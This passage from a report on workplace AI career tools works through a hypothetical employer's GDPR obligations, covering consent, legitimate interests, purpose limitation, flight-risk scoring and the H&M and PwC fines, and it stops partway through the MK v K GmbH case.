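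Evidence from hiring software raises a more basic doubt about whether scores are stable. For *Humanless Resources?*, published in July 2026, Privacy International set up ten identical job adverts on each of two recruitment platforms, Manatal and Talenteria, and applied to each advert with an identical CV. The scores differed, and on Talenteria the gap was large enough to decide between an interview and a rejection. CVs that ChatGPT wrote from the wording of the advert also scored higher than human-written ones, even though they lacked the names of employers and universities.

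Cosine similarity gives the same result every time for the same vectors, but a language model's score can vary between runs. Tallenbach can check for this before launch by scoring the same profile against the same vacancy ten times.

### What a flight-risk score gets wrong

Independent tests of commercial flight-risk scores are hard to find, so the rates in this example are invented. Suppose 200 of Tallenbach's 2,000 employees will leave in the coming year, and the vendor's tool flags 70% of them and 20% of the employees who will stay.

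| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will leave | 140 | 60 | 200 |
| Will stay | 360 | 1,440 | 1,800 |
| Total | 500 | 1,500 | 2,000 |

The tool flags 500 people. Of these, 140 (28%) leave, and the other 360 had no plans to go. Stayers outnumber leavers nine to one, so even a fairly small error rate among stayers produces more wrong flags than correct ones.

A vendor could describe the same tool as 79% accurate, because it classifies 1,580 of the 2,000 people correctly. A tool that flagged nobody would be 90% accurate. The more useful figures are the share of leavers the tool flags, the share of stayers it wrongly flags, and the share of staff who usually leave. If the tool wrongly flagged 5% of stayers instead of 20%, it would flag 230 people, and 61% of them would leave. If it kept its original rates but only 100 employees were going to leave, it would flag 450 people,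 and 70 of them, or 16%, would leave.

Employees the tool flags are seven times as likely to leave as those it does not (28% against 4%). Tallenbach could use the scores, without names, to estimate how many engineers to recruit. The harm starts when a manager receives a list of names. She might offer a flagged engineer more interesting work, or she might decide that an expensive training course would be wasted on him. If he then resigns because others keep getting the courses, the system records a correct prediction, even though the flag contributed to his resignation.

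### When employers reuse private information

The clearest example of what can happen to personal information from friendly conversations involves no AI. According to the Hamburg data protection regulator's press release, *Hamburg Commissioner Fines H&M 35.3 Million Euro for Data Protection Violations* (EDPB, 2020), managers at the clothing chain's Nuremberg service centre had kept extensive notes on the private lives of part of the workforce since at least 2014.

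Much of the material came from what the company called Welcome Back Talks, which team leaders held with employees after a holiday or sick leave, even a short one. In many cases the team leader then wrote down what the employee had said about the holiday, along with symptoms and diagnoses. Some supervisors picked up more in casual conversations, from harmless details to family problems and religious beliefs. They stored some of it on a network drive, where up to 50 other managers could read parts of it. Some notes were very detailed and covered a person's problems over a long period.

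Managers combined the notes with detailed records of each person's work and used the resulting profiles in employment decisions. The regulator considered that combination a particularly serious intrusion.

The practice came to light in October 2019, when a configuration error opened the notes to the whole company for several hours and the press reported it. The regulator ordered H&M to freeze the drive and hand over its contents, about 60 gigabytes of data, and questioned numerous witnesses, who confirmed the practice. In October 2020 it fined the company €35,258,707.95 for monitoring several hundred employees. This was then the second-largest GDPR fine on a single company, according to the BBC's *H&M fined for breaking GDPR over employee surveillance*.

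H&M apologised, agreed to pay the employees considerable compensation, and appointed a data protection coordinator. Simmons & Simmons' *Fine issued against H&M for data protection violations* reports that the company also replaced managers at the centre and gave leaders extra training in privacy and labour law. The regulator praised this response but still called the fine adequate to deter other companies.

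A career assistant can build up the same kind of record with less effort. Kern's message about her treatment contains what an H&M team leader would have noted after a Welcome Back Talk, except that she typed it herself and a search can find it in seconds. The H&M notes also came from conversations that sounded supportive, as a coaching chat does.

Most evidence about the reuse of data from career tools is opinion. Roepe's *AI-Powered Career Development Brings Great Potential. It Also Brings Ethical Risks* quotes Chris McClean, who leads on digital ethics at the consultancy Avanade, as saying that people who complete training may be first in line for promotion or the best projects. A record of finished courses can thus become a test for promotion without anyone deciding that it should. Dieter Veldsman of the Academy to Innovate HR, a training provider, asks whether employees should share their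 ambitions with an employer at all if an algorithm will process them. Manish Majumdar, head of personnel at the Indian firm Centum Electronics, told the trade magazine HRKatha that a company could use AI coaching conversations for other purposes.

Data from monitoring software can distort an appraisal. In KSL's *As workplace surveillance grows, experts say it's good to know the ways*, an Associated Press report from August 2026, the pharmacist Lannie Duong says that her employer timed her phone calls and appointments and asked in her reviews why she took so long. She often worked through interpreters with patients who spoke little English, which a count of minutes does not show. She went on medical leave and says the employer later ended her employment. This is one person's account, and the software measured time, not skills, but a skills record could easily be just as poor a measure of someone's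 work. If Tallenbach had to cut 100 jobs, it would already hold a skill score for every employee, and Kern might never learn whether hers had affected the decision.

### Who else receives the data

Information can also leave the company. Researchers from Northeastern University, Vanderbilt University and the University of California, Berkeley tested nine common products that track working time and activity, including Hubstaff, Deputy and Time Doctor 2 (*Workplace monitoring platforms are sharing your data*, Northeastern University, 2026). They signed up as an employer, set up the software, logged in as a worker and recorded the data it sent out.

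All nine products sent data that identified the worker, such as name, email address or employer, to outside companies within a single session. The researchers counted 121 instances, 76 of them involving managers, and the recipients included Facebook, Google and Microsoft. The products also sent details of online activity, such as internet addresses, device information and pages visited, to 145 different outside domains, with each product contacting between 14 and 54 of them. Three of the nine could collect a worker's precise location at any time, even when the app was running in the background.

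Only two of the nine vendors named any recipients in their public documents, and both lists were incomplete. An employer who relied on the privacy policy would therefore have been misled.

Press reports, including one from Fortune (2026), described "hundreds" of data brokers and technology companies, which is more than the 145 domains in the study. Some recipients, such as the payment company Stripe, provide services that a product may need to work. The researchers recorded what the software sent but did not trace what the recipients did with it. Northeastern University lists whether companies sell or price worker data among the questions for further research. The researchers warn, however, that outsiders could use such data to infer how committed a worker is to the job, which is close to a flight-risk score held by someone other than the employer.

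None of the nine is a career-development tool. But many career tools also run in a web browser, and the browser versions in the study shared data about three times as often as the mobile apps. Tallenbach's IT staff can repeat the test in an afternoon by opening the assistant under an invented employee's name and recording every outside address it contacts.

ChatGPT's business accounts give employers much the same access to staff chats as Microsoft's Copilot does. The Mozilla Foundation quotes OpenAI as saying that a customer's administrators can obtain a log of conversations, typically for lawsuits, investigations or audits. If Kern ended up in a dispute with Tallenbach, the people on the other side might be able to read all her chats.

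### What staff hold back

Employees who expect somebody to read their data may start to censor themselves. For *Beyond the hype*, Ekandjo (2025) interviewed New Zealand workers who used Viva Insights, a Microsoft assistant that analyses work habits, and had them keep journals. One feature invites people to pick a face that matches their mood. Workers said they "do the smiley faces" but were "always a bit worried" about choosing a frowning one, because they did not know who might be recording it. If enough people hide low moods, the company's mood figures will overstate how happy its employees are.

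In an experiment by the economists Zoë Cullen, Danielle Li and Shengwu Li, people were more likely to withhold their data after learning how companies can use it. The economists recruited 971 people from an online survey site and showed a random half a video explaining that companies can train AI on records of workers' behaviour, including their survey answers. The rest saw a similar video without that information. All were then offered a $10 bonus to share their past survey data. Of those who had seen the explanation, 41% refused, compared with 25% of the others, according to Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Hidden Economics of Workplace AI*. The participants were paid online workers and risked nothing with an employer. Staff who depend on the company for a promotion might hold back more, or might feel less able to refuse.

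Observation changes behaviour in other ways. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) describes an experiment in which workers relied less on an AI's advice when an evaluator could see how much they used it, and their results suffered. They did so even though they knew the evaluators would judge only their expected accuracy. Similarly, an employee may ignore a useful suggestion if she thinks her manager can see which ones she accepts. In *When an AI Judges Your Work*, Almog, Lippman and Martin (2026) found that people who knew an AI would grade them produced more work, but of lower quality for a given amount. Staff using a career tool could likewise collect course certificates because the software counts them.

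*Human coaches and AI coaching agents* (Passmore, Tee and colleagues, 2025), the only study here of an actual AI coach, compared 28 professionals who had one session with an AI coach and 35 who had one with a human. Participants rated the session's confidentiality out of 100. The average was 75 for the AI and 92 for the human, but the difference was not statistically significant and the medians were almost identical, at 97.5 and 97. Most users of the AI trusted it about as much as the others trusted a person, but a minority trusted it very little. Participants had chosen to take part and knew that researchers would read any session they saved. The study did not measure what people left out of their sessions.

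### What employers and employees gain

Passmore and colleagues also make the case for AI coaches, which are available at any hour, work in many languages and cost a fraction of what human coaches do. Companies have usually kept human coaches for senior staff, so a service engineer like Kern may otherwise have no coach at all. Their earlier review of 16 studies, with 2,312 participants, found that people consider AI coaches accessible, convenient and psychologically safe, but found little evidence on their effects. In their own comparison, clients rated the AI far below human coaches for new insights (40 against 83) and for reaching goals (38 against 87). The AI ran on a 2024 model, and newer ones may do better.

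Some workers in Ekandjo's study valued the assistant as a "safety net" that helped them set priorities and notice habits they would have missed. Others found its advice useless for jobs that require constant contact with colleagues. Such tools attract employers because they offer a better view of workers' skills and a cheaper way to develop them. Prasanna Tambe of the Wharton School told Roepe that the tools could bring training to people who have historically had little access to it. He expects the gains to be uneven, because the software has the most information about people whose work leaves a large digital record in a widely used language.

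HR Dive reports, in its summary of The Conference Board's *A Coach for Every Worker*, that AI can take over a coach's paperwork and support employees between sessions. The Conference Board recommends that HR chiefs be open about how they use the data and how confidential it is, and that they set rules for referring distressed employees to a human coach.

These benefits do not all require the same data. To suggest the service planner job, Tallenbach's assistant needs to know Kern's skills and that she wants to travel less, but not why. No benefit that employees report depends on a flight-risk score.

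## When an employee's consent counts

Under Article 6 of the GDPR, an organisation may process personal data only on one of six legal bases, one of which is consent. The GDPR sets strict conditions for valid consent, and an employee who depends on the company for her salary is rarely free to refuse. Clicking "I agree" in a career assistant is therefore rarely valid consent. Consent may cover some optional features of a tool like Tallenbach's, but it will not cover the whole profile.

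### The conditions, applied to a career tool

The GDPR defines consent as a "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous indication of the data subject's wishes", where the data subject is the person the data describes. That person can withdraw consent at any time. If any condition fails, the consent is invalid. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) explains each condition in *Guidelines 05/2020 on consent under Regulation 2016/679* (2020) and published a short checklist, *Consent under GDPR*, in May 2026.

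Consent must also come before the processing starts. Career tools often fail this requirement because they usually build a profile from personnel records before the employee first logs in. A consent screen at first login comes too late for the job titles, ratings and inferred skills already in the system. At that point Tallenbach could ask Jutta Kern's permission only for processing that has not yet begun, such as the chat.

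Consent is **freely given** only if a person can refuse or withdraw it without suffering for it. Two of the Board's examples show how it applies this test. In one, a phone app asks for motion data it does not need, then works only in part after a user withdraws her consent. The Board considers her consent invalid from the start, so the company must delete the data. In the other, a fashion retailer asks newsletter readers about their preferences to tailor its discounts. A reader who withdraws gets the general discounts again, which the Board accepts because she has lost only a permissible incentive.

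Kern is in much the same position as the newsletter reader if she can refuse tailored suggestions and still search every vacancy and course. She is closer to the app user if Tallenbach lists its vacancies only inside the assistant. Tallenbach could not point to a public job site as an alternative, because the Board does not count another organisation's service as one.

Consent must be **specific**, so an organisation with several purposes needs a separate agreement for each. The Board rejects vague purposes such as "improving user experience". In one of its examples, a cable television company uses viewing habits, with consent, to suggest films. If the company later wants to let other firms use this data for advertising, it needs new consent. By the same reasoning, Kern's agreement to course suggestions would not allow Tallenbach to use the same data in pay reviews.

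Consent is **informed** only if the person knows, before agreeing, who the controller is, the purpose of each use, the kinds of data involved and her right to withdraw. Where relevant, she must also know about automated decisions and the risks of sending data outside the EU. The request must name every controller that relies on the consent, but it need not name processors. If the vendor wants to use chats to improve its own product, the request must therefore name the vendor.

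AI makes this condition harder to meet. The data protection regulator of the German state of Baden-Württemberg (LfDI Baden-Württemberg, 2024) points out that even specialists cannot always trace how a complex system processes data. It treats growing complexity as a strong sign that consent is a poor legal basis, although clear information about the main points can partly make up for the complexity. Tallenbach could truthfully tell Kern that the assistant looks for skills in her chats, but Kern still could not foresee that a remark about a rota would lower her score for the data analyst job.

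In the experiment by Cullen, Li and Li, people refused to share their data more often once they knew how companies could use it. So some people who agree to a vague notice would probably have refused a clear one. The Board suggests testing the wording on a panel and rewriting it until the panel understands it.

Consent must be **unambiguous**, which means the employee has to give it through a deliberate act. Silence, a pre-ticked box, scrolling or continuing to use a service does not count. By default, Microsoft's People Skills uses AI to infer skills for everyone who has not opted out, so an employer that keeps this setting does not have its staff's consent and needs another legal basis. If an employer relies on consent to process health data, such as Kern's remark about her treatment, the employee must give that consent in an express statement.

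The employer must be able to prove all of this. The Board suggests keeping a record of the session in which the person agreed, with a copy of the information shown on screen. Consent has no fixed expiry date, but it no longer holds if the processing changes considerably. If Tallenbach's vendor added a feature that read meeting transcripts, the consent employees gave last year would not cover it. Even with consent, an employer must follow the GDPR's other principles, so it cannot collect unnecessary data or use data unfairly.

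### Why the Board doubts employees' consent

The Board's main objection is that employees depend on their employer, so they are unlikely to be able to refuse without "the fear or real risk of detrimental effects". Its examples are requests to accept camera monitoring or to fill out assessment forms. A career tool's skills questionnaire is similar to an assessment form. The Board concludes that consent "cannot and should not" be the legal basis for most processing of staff data.

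The European Data Protection Board accepts employee consent only in exceptional cases, where refusing has "no adverse consequences at all". In its example, a film crew will be filming part of an office, and the employer asks the people who sit there whether they agree to appear in the background. Those who refuse get equivalent desks elsewhere until filming ends. The Board's predecessor, the Article 29 Working Party, took the same position in its *WP29 opinion on data processing at work*.

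The film crew leaves after a few days, and nobody will remember at the next promotion round who moved desks, but a career tool gives the people who decide on promotions information that bears on their decision. Since fear of a bad outcome is enough to make consent unfree, a promise from Tallenbach that nobody will suffer for refusing may not make consent free. Losing tailored job suggestions can also matter more than losing the tailored discounts in the newsletter example, because an employee might miss a job she wanted.

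### The Greek fine against a PwC company

Greece's data protection authority, the Hellenic DPA (2019), took an even stricter view when it fined PricewaterhouseCoopers Business Solutions €150,000. After a complaint, it investigated how the company had required staff to consent to the processing of their personal data. Staff had to sign a "Statement of Acceptance of Terms of Personal Data Processing" (Bloomberg Law, *PwC's Data Practices Rejected in GDPR Rebuke*, 2019).

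The regulator found that the company needed the data to carry out employment contracts, meet legal duties and run its business. The company was relying on those legal bases but had never told its staff, who wrongly believed the processing depended on their agreement. It also could not produce internal documents showing how it had chosen its legal basis. Instead, it had asked employees to acknowledge in writing that the data was relevant and appropriate, which in the regulator's view shifted the company's burden of proof onto them.

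The company had three months to bring its processing into compliance. The fine was about 0.36% of its net turnover of €41.9 million. According to Ius Laboris (2019), an alliance of employment law firms, it was the first fine the authority had imposed under the GDPR, and PwC had 490 employees in Greece.

The regulator wrote that consent in employment "cannot be regarded as freely given" and mentioned none of the Board's exceptions. But the case concerned ordinary personnel data that the company would have processed whether or not its employees consented. It did not involve an optional service, so it does not settle whether employees can consent to career coaching.

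The case suggests a simple way to check any consent form, by asking what the company would do if everybody refused. Tallenbach would still keep Kern's job title, work history and performance ratings, so asking for her permission to hold them would mislead her. The Board calls it "fundamentally unfair" to tell people that processing rests on their consent when it rests on something else.

### The case for optional coaching

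Some lawyers think that a voluntary career tool can fall within the Board's exception. The Romanian law firm bpv Grigorescu calls consent "tricky" in employment but says it may work for optional programmes if staff can withdraw without negative consequences. Its examples include AI tools that analyse employees' behaviour to offer personal feedback, coaching or career development plans. British guidance does not forbid employers to rely on consent either, according to Birketts' *Greek data protection authority fines PwC over unlawful processing of employee data*, but an employer must be very confident that it can show staff have a free choice.

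German law makes it easier to argue that an employee's consent counts. Under Section 26(2) of the Federal Data Protection Act (Federal Ministry of Justice translation), courts and employers must consider how dependent the employee is and the circumstances in which she agreed. Consent may be free "in particular" if it brings her a legal or economic advantage, or if she and the employer are pursuing the same interests. She must normally consent in written or electronic form, and the employer must inform her in text form of the purpose of the processing and her right to withdraw consent.

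Coaching seems to meet both tests. Kern would get advice about her own career, and Tallenbach would fill a vacancy with someone it already knows. But according to Baker McKenzie's *Data Processing in the Employment Context* (2024), the German legislator's example was permission to use company IT systems for private purposes. An employee who may check her private email at work gains a small convenience, and her employer learns little about her abilities. A career tool offers a larger advantage but collects much more information.

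An employer and an employee can share an interest in one use of the data but not in another. Kern and Tallenbach both want her to find a suitable job in the company, but their interests conflict if the best advice would be to leave for a competitor. A flight-risk score serves only Tallenbach. An employer therefore has to apply section 26(2) to each use separately.

The future of the German consent rule, section 26(2), is a little uncertain. In March 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on a provision in the state of Hesse almost identical to the first sentence of section 26(1), Germany's general rule on staff data. Baker McKenzie explains that the Hesse provision seemed only to repeat the GDPR, whereas national employment rules have to add something more specific. In May 2023 Germany's Federal Labour Court held that section 26 does not apply without restriction, according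 to a presentation by Cardillo (2025), *Entwurf eines neuen Beschäftigtendatengesetz*. The European ruling did not concern section 26(2), which does add detail.

A replacement has been planned for some time. A draft employee data act from October 2024 contained its own rules on consent, according to an entry by the insurer Allianz in the German parliament's lobby register, *Reform des Beschäftigtendatenschutzes* (2024). In February 2026, a presentation from the union-linked Hans-Böckler-Stiftung (2026) still listed such an act among the government's plans. Tallenbach should check the current text before launch.

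Older German case law needs similar care. In two pre-GDPR cases about photos and videos of staff in marketing, the Federal Labour Court accepted employees' voluntary consent, as National Law Review's *Employee Consent to Use of Personal Data Reliable Under German Law* (2015) reports. The court added that an employee who revokes consent must take the employer's interests into account. That is hard to reconcile with the GDPR, which lets people withdraw consent at any time without giving a reason.

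### What workers say about an optional tool

The case for optional coaching assumes that employees would feel free to say no. Chowdhary, Suh and colleagues (2023) tested that assumption in a Microsoft Research study, *Can Workers Meaningfully Consent to Workplace Wellbeing Technologies?* They held five focus groups and one interview, each about 90 minutes long, with 15 people from ten organisations in the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and India. The participants included managers, lawyers, AI developers and people with experience of union organising or patient advocacy.

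The participants imagined that their employer had introduced Amellio, an invented app that collects data through a work device and a wearable sensor and gives workers insights into their own wellbeing. Using it was voluntary, but managers encouraged it. The researchers showed a sketch of the app's consent screen and discussed it using the five criteria that Planned Parenthood, an American reproductive health organisation, uses for sexual consent, which must be freely given, reversible, informed, enthusiastic and specific. All of these except enthusiasm have a close counterpart in the GDPR.

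Participants saw obstacles to consent in both the workplace and the technology. Employers control people's income and, in the United States, often their health insurance, and some participants doubted that an employer would put staff wellbeing ahead of profit. Several said workers might agree because they did not want to disappoint a manager or damage the relationship. One thought an offer to the whole workforce would be fine but an offer to one person would feel coercive. Participants also objected to having to accept all or none of Amellio's data collection, and to consent screens that appear once and are hard to find again.

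The researchers then showed sketches of three remedies. The first was a better consent screen, with more detail and separate choices for different kinds of data. Participants liked the choices, but one felt that the screen was still written as if she would say yes. The second was a conversation with the worker's manager and one of the app's developers about any concerns. Participants liked this less, because raising a concern would identify the person who had it. An autistic participant did not want such a conversation to disclose their autism to a manager. The third was a government policy on how employers handle health data. Participants generally wanted stronger regulation, though some doubted that companies would comply.

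Participants also suggested remedies of their own:

- asking people to opt in, with no penalty or different treatment for those who do not;
- keeping managers from knowing who has signed up;
- consent for each feature, with regular reminders of what a person has agreed to;
- time to think before answering;
- group discussions, or a mentor in place of the manager;
- oversight by an outside body;
- the right to have data erased after leaving the company.

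Some of these remedies may conflict. One participant warned that people who get too many requests end up agreeing to all of them or refusing all of them. The same participant suggested that employers could instead offer something like a $500 allowance that workers could spend on their health without the employer knowing how.

The study was small and the app was imaginary, so the findings show which obstacles people can foresee but not how often those obstacles occur. All the participants were white or Asian and highly educated, and most worked in technology. The researchers note that typical workers may know much less about data systems. Such workers might find it even harder to judge a consent request.

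Most of the concerns about power apply at least as strongly to career tools, because they deal directly with promotion. One participant said the most important thing would be to introduce the app as a way to help her grow in her job, not as a way to help managers. It is easier to present a career coach this way than a stress monitor.

Employees can hide a refusal from managers less easily with a talent marketplace than with a wellbeing app. A wellbeing app can work without any manager seeing its results, but a talent marketplace exists partly to show people to managers, so anyone missing from the list has visibly stayed out or left. Data collection also differs, since Amellio gathers data in the background, while Kern chooses what to type in a chat. That difference largely disappears if the career tool also infers skills from documents and meetings.

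### Testing Tallenbach's assistant

Tallenbach can ask four questions about each use of the data. It should ask them for both sites, because the GDPR probably covers the Californian staff's profiles too.

**Can staff refuse without losing access to jobs or training?** Tallenbach can publish every vacancy and course on its intranet, accept applications there on equal terms, and offer career conversations with someone in the personnel department. That would cover Kern's own searches, but when the assistant recommends people who have not applied for a vacancy, the manager would not see the name of an engineer who had refused. Tallenbach could greatly reduce this disadvantage by letting managers rank only people who have applied.

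**Can employees accept one use and refuse another?** The assistant needs separate switches for the chat, its memory of past chats, inferring skills from chats and showing those skills to managers. All of them should be off by default. The consent request should explain what employees unavoidably lose by refusing a use. For example, without memory, the assistant cannot give advice based on earlier conversations.

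An employee's refusal should stay hidden from managers, so they should not see a field marked "declined". Totals can also reveal who refused, since a report showing five skill profiles for a team of six nearly identifies the sixth person. If inferred skills stay private until Kern confirms them, a colleague who sees her short profile cannot tell whether she refused the feature, rejected the suggestions or never opened the tool.

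The table applies these questions to the main uses of Kern's data.

| Use of Kern's data | What she loses by refusing | Could consent be valid? |
|---|---|---|
| Coaching chat closed to managers | The chat; a human adviser remains available | Probably, if the request mentions that compliance staff can search chats |
| Memory of earlier chats | Continuity between conversations | Probably, with its own switch |
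| Skills inferred from chats, private until she confirms them | Some tailored suggestions | Probably, with its own switch |
| Recommending her to managers when she has not applied | Chances at jobs she may not know about | Doubtful |
| Improving the vendor's product | Nothing | Possibly, if the request names the vendor and the vendor can later remove her data |
| Job title, work history and ratings | She has no real choice | No, because Tallenbach would keep them anyway |
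| Flight-risk score | Nothing she would want | No, because refusing could itself look like a sign that she plans to leave |

Withdrawing consent must be as easy as giving it. The Board describes a music festival that breaks this rule by collecting consent with one click on a ticket site but making people phone a call centre on business days to withdraw it. If Kern agrees inside the assistant, she must be able to withdraw there too.

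If Kern withdraws her consent, processing that took place while it was valid remains lawful, such as a manager viewing one of her inferred skills last month. Tallenbach must then stop the processing and delete the data that depended on her consent, unless a separate purpose with its own legal basis justifies keeping it. Tallenbach must have decided on that purpose and told her about it beforehand. The Board does not allow an employer to switch to another legal basis, such as its legitimate interests, once consent has failed.

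If Kern withdraws her consent to having skills inferred from her chats, Tallenbach also has to delete the management skill that the assistant inferred from her remark about the rota. That skill is personal data, and it exists only because she consented. Once it is deleted, her scores for the planner and analyst jobs return to what they were before that chat.

The assistant can make this correction only if it records where each skill came from. If it stored only the final list of numbers, nobody could tell what came from chats and what came from her work history. The correction also has to cover copies. In Microsoft's Copilot, a saved memory remains after the chat that produced it is deleted, so in a tool that works the same way, Tallenbach would have to delete both the chat and the memory.

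Training a model on the chats creates a bigger problem. LfDI Baden-Württemberg warns that deleting a person's data after they withdraw consent may affect how the trained system works, and that separating out the data may take disproportionate effort. It sees far fewer problems with consent when a provider only runs the system and does not use the data to develop it further. Tallenbach can avoid most of the problem with a contract that forbids the vendor to train any model on employees' chats.

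## Legal bases other than consent, and limits on reuse

Consent covers only a few optional features of a career-development tool, so an employer needs another legal basis for the rest of the profile. Article 6 of the GDPR offers five others. Two, protecting somebody's life and performing a public task, rarely matter to a private company's career tool. The employment contract and legal obligations each cover a small part of the data. For most of the remaining data, the employer has to rely on its legitimate interests and justify them for each use.

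### The employment contract and legal obligations

An employer may process data that is "necessary for the performance of a contract" with the employee. Tallenbach needs Jutta Kern's bank details to pay her, and it needs to know which instruments she can repair before sending her to a customer. It was already paying her and sending her to customers before it rented a career assistant, so the contract is not a legal basis for the assistant's profiling. Adding a clause that allows profiling would not help, because Tallenbach would still not need the profile to pay her or give her work.

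The same legal basis covers steps that a person requests before entering into a contract. If Kern applies for the service planner job, Tallenbach can process her application on this basis. Tallenbach could not use this basis to rank her for a job she never applied for, because she would not have requested that step.

Legal obligation covers whatever a law requires the employer to do. If safety law obliges Tallenbach to prove that its engineers have been trained to handle chemicals, it may record who took the course. The obligation must come from EU or member state law, so a Californian safety statute cannot supply this basis for the records of Tallenbach's Californian engineers, even though the company must obey it. Tallenbach would have to rely on legitimate interests for those records.

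### Legitimate interests in three steps

An employer may also process data when this is necessary for its own or a third party's legitimate interests, unless the employee's interests or fundamental rights override them. Public authorities cannot use this basis for their official tasks, so a German city administration using the same career assistant would need a different legal basis.

The test has three steps. The employer must have a genuine and lawful interest, such as filling vacancies. The processing must be necessary for that interest, which rules it out if a less intrusive method would work about as well. The employer must then weigh its interest against the effects on employees. Under the GDPR's preamble, this balance depends partly on what people can reasonably expect, given their relationship with the organisation.

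An employer has to be able to prove that it complies, so it should write down its reasoning before the processing starts. "Talent management" is too broad a purpose to assess, because it could mean suggesting a course or choosing whom to dismiss, so Tallenbach tests each use separately.

### Course recommendations

Tallenbach sells new instruments every year and needs engineers who can repair them. It has a genuine interest in putting employees on suitable courses, and they share that interest.

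The necessity step determines how much data the tool may use. If Tallenbach sent everybody the full course catalogue, few engineers would read hundreds of entries to find the two that matter to them. To do better, the assistant needs Kern's job title, listed skills and completed courses. Reading her documents, meeting transcripts and performance ratings would probably improve its suggestions a little, but would be far more intrusive. Tallenbach should leave those sources out unless a trial shows that the suggestions are useless without them.

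With that smaller set of data, the balance favours Tallenbach. Employees expect their employer to know their job and their training, and a bad suggestion wastes only a few seconds of Kern's time. She can see the data, correct it and ignore the suggestions. The balance would change if her manager received a list of the suggestions she had ignored, because that would give her a reason to take courses she did not want.

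### Flight-risk scores

Replacing an experienced engineer is slow and expensive, so Tallenbach also has a genuine interest in keeping its staff. A flight-risk score therefore passes the first step as easily as a course recommendation does.

At the second step, the answer depends on what Tallenbach wants to do with the score. Last year's departures by site and job give a reasonable estimate of how many engineers to recruit next year, so that purpose doesn't require a score for Kern. If Tallenbach wants to persuade particular people to stay, it needs names, and the score has some value because flagged employees left more often than others in the earlier example.

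But the same tool missed 30% of the people who left. Tallenbach could offer every employee a yearly career conversation, which would also reach those people and require no prediction. It could also improve pay or travel schedules in the teams that lose the most people. These measures might cost more than a list of names, but a lower cost alone does not make the score necessary.

Even if it succeeded, the score would very probably fail the third step. The software would use absences, ratings and possibly chats to predict something that employees normally keep from their employer, and few would expect this. Most people flagged would have no plans to leave, yet the flag could count against them, and employees who never see the score cannot correct it. Showing it to them would remove the secrecy, but Kern would know that her employer was watching for signs of resignation, and she might stop using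 the assistant.

Course recommendations and flight-risk scores both serve a sensible business interest, but they have different outcomes. A course recommendation needs little data that employees would mind sharing, and they can ignore it. A flight-risk score uses more sensitive data and is often wrong, and other people use it in making decisions. Tallenbach can still count departures by site and job if it reports only on groups large enough to hide individuals.

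### Reusing development data in appraisals

Under Article 5 of the GDPR, an organisation must collect data for specified and explicit purposes and must not use it later in a way that is incompatible with them. This rule, called purpose limitation, is important in career tools because the data that helps Kern choose a course could also help her manager rate her.

Article 6(4) lists five factors for deciding whether a new use is compatible with the original purpose. The table applies them to two ways Tallenbach might reuse its course and skills data.

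| Factor | Planning next year's training budget | Rating Kern in her yearly appraisal |
|---|---|---|
| Link between the purposes | Close, since both concern training | Weak, since the tool was meant to help her and the appraisal judges her |
| Context of collection | Staff would expect an employer to count course places | Staff used the tool for advice and depend on the employer that would now rate them |
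| Kind of data | Course names and totals | Guesses about her skills, some of them possibly wrong |
| Consequences for the employee | Slight | May affect her pay and promotion |
| Safeguards | Totals without names | Kern could check her skills first, which would remove some errors |

Using Kern's data for budgeting is compatible with the reason she supplied it, but using it for appraisal is not. Letting her check the data would make the appraisal more accurate but would not change that reason. H&M's managers similarly used private conversations in employment decisions.

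Tallenbach could instead name appraisal as a purpose from the start. Employees would then know about it, but the company would still need a legal basis and would have to show that this data is necessary for appraisal. Staff might also become less candid, which would make the course suggestions worse. A simpler solution is to let Kern choose which skills and courses to bring to her appraisal, so that her manager sees only those.

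The compatibility test does not help with chats that Tallenbach collected on the basis of consent, because a new purpose then requires new consent.

California does not require employers to have one of the six legal bases for collecting data, but the CCPA limits reuse. A business may use personal information only as reasonably necessary and proportionate to the purpose for which it collected the information, or to another disclosed purpose that is compatible with the context of collection. Tallenbach's 500 Californian employees therefore have some protection against the same reuse.

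### How much data, and for how long

Data minimisation means that personal data must be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for its purpose. This is easier to achieve with a form, where the employer chooses the fields, than in a chat window, where users can write anything. The assistant should therefore tell users that it does not need the reasons behind a request, and the vendor should set it up not to store health details that users mention anyway.

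Under the GDPR's storage limitation principle, an organisation may keep data in identifiable form only for as long as the purpose requires. The GDPR sets no fixed period, so Tallenbach has to work out when each item stops being useful. It can now fill most of the gaps in its data map.

- **Copies of performance ratings.** Course suggestions do not need them, so Tallenbach removes them from the tool and no longer has to set a period.
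- **Skills inferred from chats.** The assistant deletes them after 90 days unless Kern confirms them. Confirmed skills join the list she maintains herself.
- **The assistant's memory.** If the vendor cannot set an expiry date, Tallenbach leaves the feature switched off.
- **Clicks and searches.** Tallenbach planned to keep these for 12 months. It can run a trial with three months of data and shorten the period if the suggestions are no worse.
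- **Flight-risk scores.** Tallenbach does not create them.

The 90-day period is a choice, not a legal limit. Another employer could defend a longer period if staff used the tool only once a year, but it would have to explain why.

An item can also have a purpose that lasts longer than the others. Security staff might need the audit entries for 180 days to investigate a break-in. Tallenbach may keep them for that purpose, but a manager may not use them to find out how often Kern asks for career advice.

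### National and collective rules under Article 88

Article 88 of the GDPR allows member states to adopt "more specific rules" on employees' data, either by law or through collective agreements. Collective agreements include those between an employer and its works council, a body that employees elect to represent them. The rules must contain suitable and specific measures to protect employees' dignity, interests and fundamental rights, with particular attention to transparency, data transfers within a group of companies, and monitoring at work.

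In C-34/21, a case from the German state of Hesse decided on 30 March 2023, the Court of Justice of the EU considered how specific the rules have to be. During the pandemic, schools there had streamed lessons by video with the consent of pupils or their parents but without asking the teachers. The state relied on a provision that allowed employers to process staff data where the employment relationship required it.

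The Court summarised its answer in a later judgment, *MK v K GmbH* (2024). A national rule must contain something specific to employment that differs from the GDPR's general rules, aim to protect employees, and include the safeguards that Article 88 requires. If a rule fails these conditions, national courts must disregard it and apply the GDPR directly.

Section 26(1) of Germany's Federal Data Protection Act closely resembles the Hesse provision, so Tallenbach should not rely on it alone. If Tallenbach has also assessed legitimate interests as a legal basis, it can still argue that basis if a court sets section 26(1) aside.

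### MK v K GmbH

According to *European Court of Justice*, a commentary by the law firm CMS, German employers often use works agreements as the legal basis for personnel software, and German labour courts had largely allowed the parties some flexibility in them. The case that ended this practice concerned Workday, whose career features were discussed earlier.

The employer, K GmbH, kept its personnel data in SAP software. In 2017 its parent group decided to introduce Workday as a single personnel system for all its companies. K GmbH copied employee data from SAP to a server of the parent company in the United States so that the group could test the new system.

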